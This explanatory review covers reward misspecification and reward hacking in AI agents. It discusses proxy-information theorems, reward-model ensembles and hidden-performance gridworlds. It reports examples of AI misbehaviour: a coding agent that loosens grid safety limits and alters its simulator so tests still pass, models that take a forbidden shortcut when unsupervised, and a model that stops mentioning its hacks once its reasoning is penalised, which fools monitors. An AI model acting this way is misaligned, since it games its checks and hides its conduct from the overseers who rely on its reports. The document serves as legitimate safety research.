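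| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF, which uses both | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |

Safe RLHF, which rewards helpfulness while limiting average harm, prevented the collapse in harmlessness. This is evidence for including harm in the training signal, but a weighted sum of the two might also have prevented the collapse.

### Low impact and set points

Some researchers have looked for a general safety objective that would cover concerns nobody has listed. One idea is to penalize the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reviews proposals that measure the distance between the actual state and the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

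These proposals depend on which variables describe the state. If none of them measures noise, the penalty for the horn is still zero. Comparing the state with the result of doing nothing can also backfire, because an agent may try to restore the default outcome once it has achieved its goal. For example, a robot that earns its reward when the customer scans a parcel could then reduce its measured impact by carrying the parcel back to the depot. Leike and colleagues suggest comparing the state with a desirable earlier one instead, or penalising only irreversible changes. The second option is close to the instruction to keep a return to the depot possible.

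Another idea is to give the agent needs with set points, so that it gains nothing by exceeding them. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can follow such goals over long runs. The models generally kept one quantity near its target but often failed to balance several. Sometimes a model began to increase one quantity without limit, and it usually did not recover. The tests gave the models only the essential quantities, as text, so difficulty reading a map can't explain the failures.

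*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable result. In a grid game with noisy observations and changing conditions, language models traded off finishing the task, saving steps and avoiding penalties against one another, without explicitly optimising for efficiency or score. Models can therefore respond to several objectives at once, but a designer can't assume that they will keep each objective within bounds.

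### How much a safe proxy must specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their model, the designer's true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy for r*, learns exactly how the environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

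They measure the proxy by how many bits of information it contains about r*. If a developer fits the proxy to a dataset of human choices, the dataset must contain at least that many bits.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or r*. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best that a fully informed agent achieves when it maximises a reward function unrelated to r*. A superintelligent robot with an untrained network as its reward might rearrange the world into whatever pattern that network scores highly. They consider cases where the primordial value is much worse than the contemporary value, and call performance catastrophic if it falls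 below a chosen threshold between the two.

Their main theorem says that a proxy can keep performance at or above the threshold V only if

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ m + s/2)

Here m is the primordial value, and s is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses whose chances of heads are V and m + s/2. Each outcome has a highest probability with which an agent could bring it about in a given environment. This probability is averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest such average for any outcome.

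If V is 0.5 and m + s/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy has to identify many safe outcomes because any given one may be out of reach. If each has a one in 100 chance of being reachable, the agent would have to check about 100 on average to find one that is.

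Four billion bits is only half a gigabyte, which a large developer could supply, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater. For a coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of records. These figures are illustrative guesses, and the practical conclusion depends on them as much as on the theorem.

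The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a similar one. And it assumes that which outcomes are good is unrelated to what the agent can achieve. A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are reachable in the same circumstances, so a group may be hardly easier to reach than one of its members. This is doubtful for broad groups. If all the outcomes in which a city keeps its electricity formed one group, and an agent could reach it half the time, the theorem would require only about 8 bits. A short description might still not be enough, but the theorem would no longer rule it out.

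Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

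### Limiting capability

In this model, an agent that knows little about its environment can't do much harm. Marklund and colleagues use this to show that even a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it gently. The agent chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting policies)

The starting policies are the best available without any information. At λ = 0 the agent picks among them at random and earns the contemporary value. As λ grows, the agent moves towards maximising the proxy, which may be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that there is some chance the starting policies differ in true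 value.

They call this result *Goldilocks' law*. It is consistent with experiments on over-optimisation, in which gold reward rises and then falls. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its original version or by stopping training early. But the theorem only proves that a suitable λ exists. Finding it requires some measure of true performance, and setting λ low enough to be safe also limits how useful the agent can be.

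### Which assumption causes the catastrophe

The theorem doesn't depend on the reward being a scalar. Suppose a designer replaces one proxy with ten evaluators and a rule that uses their scores to rank outcomes. The ranking can't contain more information about r* than the ten scores do together, and the theorem applies to the combined score as to any other proxy. Additional evaluators help only if they add information. The proof doesn't cover an agent that must keep an average within a limit, because such an agent doesn't simply maximise an expected score. However, the limit can apply only to something that a designer has described.

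The restriction to outcomes is essential. Marklund and colleagues call a reward *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome, and *deontological* if it judges the agent's actions directly, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. A reward of 1 for following one of the starting policies and 0 for anything else would guarantee the contemporary value without any information about r*. A consequentialist reward can't express this instruction, because a policy's outcome depends on the environment. However, an agent following the instruction would achieve nothing new, and the reason to reward outcomes is that an agent might cure a disease by a method nobody knows.

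It also matters that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about the environment. If the agent could first work out which outcomes were possible and then ask the designer about those, the designer would no longer need to plan for the unreachable ones, and the factor of a billion in the example would disappear. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy through feedback and questions, but leave open when this would avert catastrophe. This approach would require people who can judge the outcomes the agent describes and an agent that describes them honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't guarantee honest answers about things an evaluator can't see.

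Marklund and colleagues say their results cover "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". This claim is about objectives, which a deployed system may not maximise. As they acknowledge, developers often stop training early and then freeze the system. It is an open question whether the frozen system would still behave as if it were maximising something.

### When a second evaluator helps

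The horn example shows why combining scores cannot correct some omissions. Suppose one evaluator counts deliveries and another counts collisions. A quiet robot and a noisy one each make ten deliveries with no collisions, so both score 10 and 0. Any rule that uses only these scores must treat the two robots alike, whether it takes a sum, a minimum or a strict order of priority. If the horn adds one delivery, every rule that favours more deliveries when collisions are equal will prefer the noisy robot.

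A second evaluator is more useful when the two make different mistakes. Suppose two reward models both give a good answer its correct score of 5. A bad answer deserves 2, but the first model gives it 9 while the second gives it 2. Averaging the scores ranks the bad answer higher, 5.5 to 5. Using the lower score for each answer ranks the good answer higher, 5 to 2.

The benefit of taking the lower of two models' scores depends on how independent their mistakes are. If each model overrates 1% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, then of 10,000 bad answers, the first model overrates about 100 and both overrate only about one. If the models have identical faults, both overrate the same 100. Even with independent mistakes, a policy that tries a million bad answers will find, on average, 100 that both models overrate. Taking the lower score can also reject a good answer that only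 one model underrates.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, perhaps because their mistakes were less alike. But policies trained against the ensembles still exploited them, because all the members made similar errors.

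*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit in an experiment where several language models judged the policy's solutions to mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The policy had apparently learned to write in ways that all the judges scored highly.

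Averaging the scores of 25 judges reduces independent random error to about a fifth of a single judge's, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits the judges' joint error into a part that changes their average, which a policy can exploit, and a part that only makes them disagree, which cancels out. A developer who watches for disagreement can therefore detect faults in individual judges but not a fault they all share.

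### Performance that the agent cannot see

To detect a shared fault, a developer needs a measure that uses different information from the reward. Leike and colleagues built this separation into a set of small grid worlds in 2017. The agent learns from a visible reward R, while the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function R*, which also takes safety into account. If R and R* are the same, any failure is one of *robustness*, because the agent didn't do well enough at its task. If they differ, the task tests *specification*, because the reward omits something that matters.

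In one grid, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A box blocks the short path, and pushing it out of the way leaves it stuck in a corner, which lowers the hidden performance score, R*, by 10 but doesn't change the visible reward, R. If the path that leaves the box movable takes two more steps, it scores 2 lower than the short path on R but 8 higher on R*. Two standard learning algorithms optimised the visible reward well in these grids but did poorly on hidden performance. Leike and colleagues expected this and grant that such tests may seem unfair, since an agent can't observe R*. They reply that real designers also leave things out of rewards.

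Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and used them to test and train language models. In one task, the agent can take a short cut across a tile. It is punished for this only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden performance measure counts the violation either way. Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the bottom on both visible reward and hidden performance. After reinforcement learning, the largest scored about 40 on visible reward and 25 on hidden performance. Smaller models still learned to exploit the short cut despite a longer memory of past moves, credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration.

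In another task, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track and earns rewards for crossing arrows. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned a visible reward of about 22 but left hidden performance near zero. This is weaker evidence of a faulty reward, because Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50, so the models also failed to maximise the visible reward. They attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found and never tried a full lap.

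A good hidden score can also mislead. In a task where a tile may switch the agent off, the hidden score measures whether the agent avoids being interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose. It might have behaved differently if the tile had a different symbol.

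*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses hidden performance in five of the grid worlds and adds five office-style scenarios, such as migrating a database. The agents receive no description of the safety objectives and have to learn the dangers from experience. In one grid, an item gives 5 points of visible reward but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, and the hidden measure subtracts those 5 points.

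### When a measure becomes part of training

A model's written reasoning can reveal problems that its score doesn't show, as it did for the model that walked into the off switch. A developer might therefore want to penalize a model for writing about cheating. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally done something similar by applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well.

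Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

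Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end, so the number of silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. Even though hacking had increased, a monitor that counted admissions would show a fall of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words would show a fall of 61%.

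The model could lower its penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the figures indicate that it did the latter. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the training signal, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it rests on only two runs. Before the penalty, the reasoning was a fairly independent check on the solutions. Once the penalty applied, fewer mentions of hacks could mean either fewer hacks or less disclosure, and a developer needed evidence from the solutions themselves to tell which.

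A measure can also lose some of its value even if developers use it only to choose between finished systems. Suppose a firm trains ten equally safe robots and ranks them by a hidden safety test whose random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner's score will on average be about 7.7 points too high, because the firm has selected the robot with the luckiest result. Repeating the test on the winner would remove this bias, but it would not reveal a fault that the test always misses. If the firm keeps choosing designs by the same test, it will favour any design that exploits this gap in the test.
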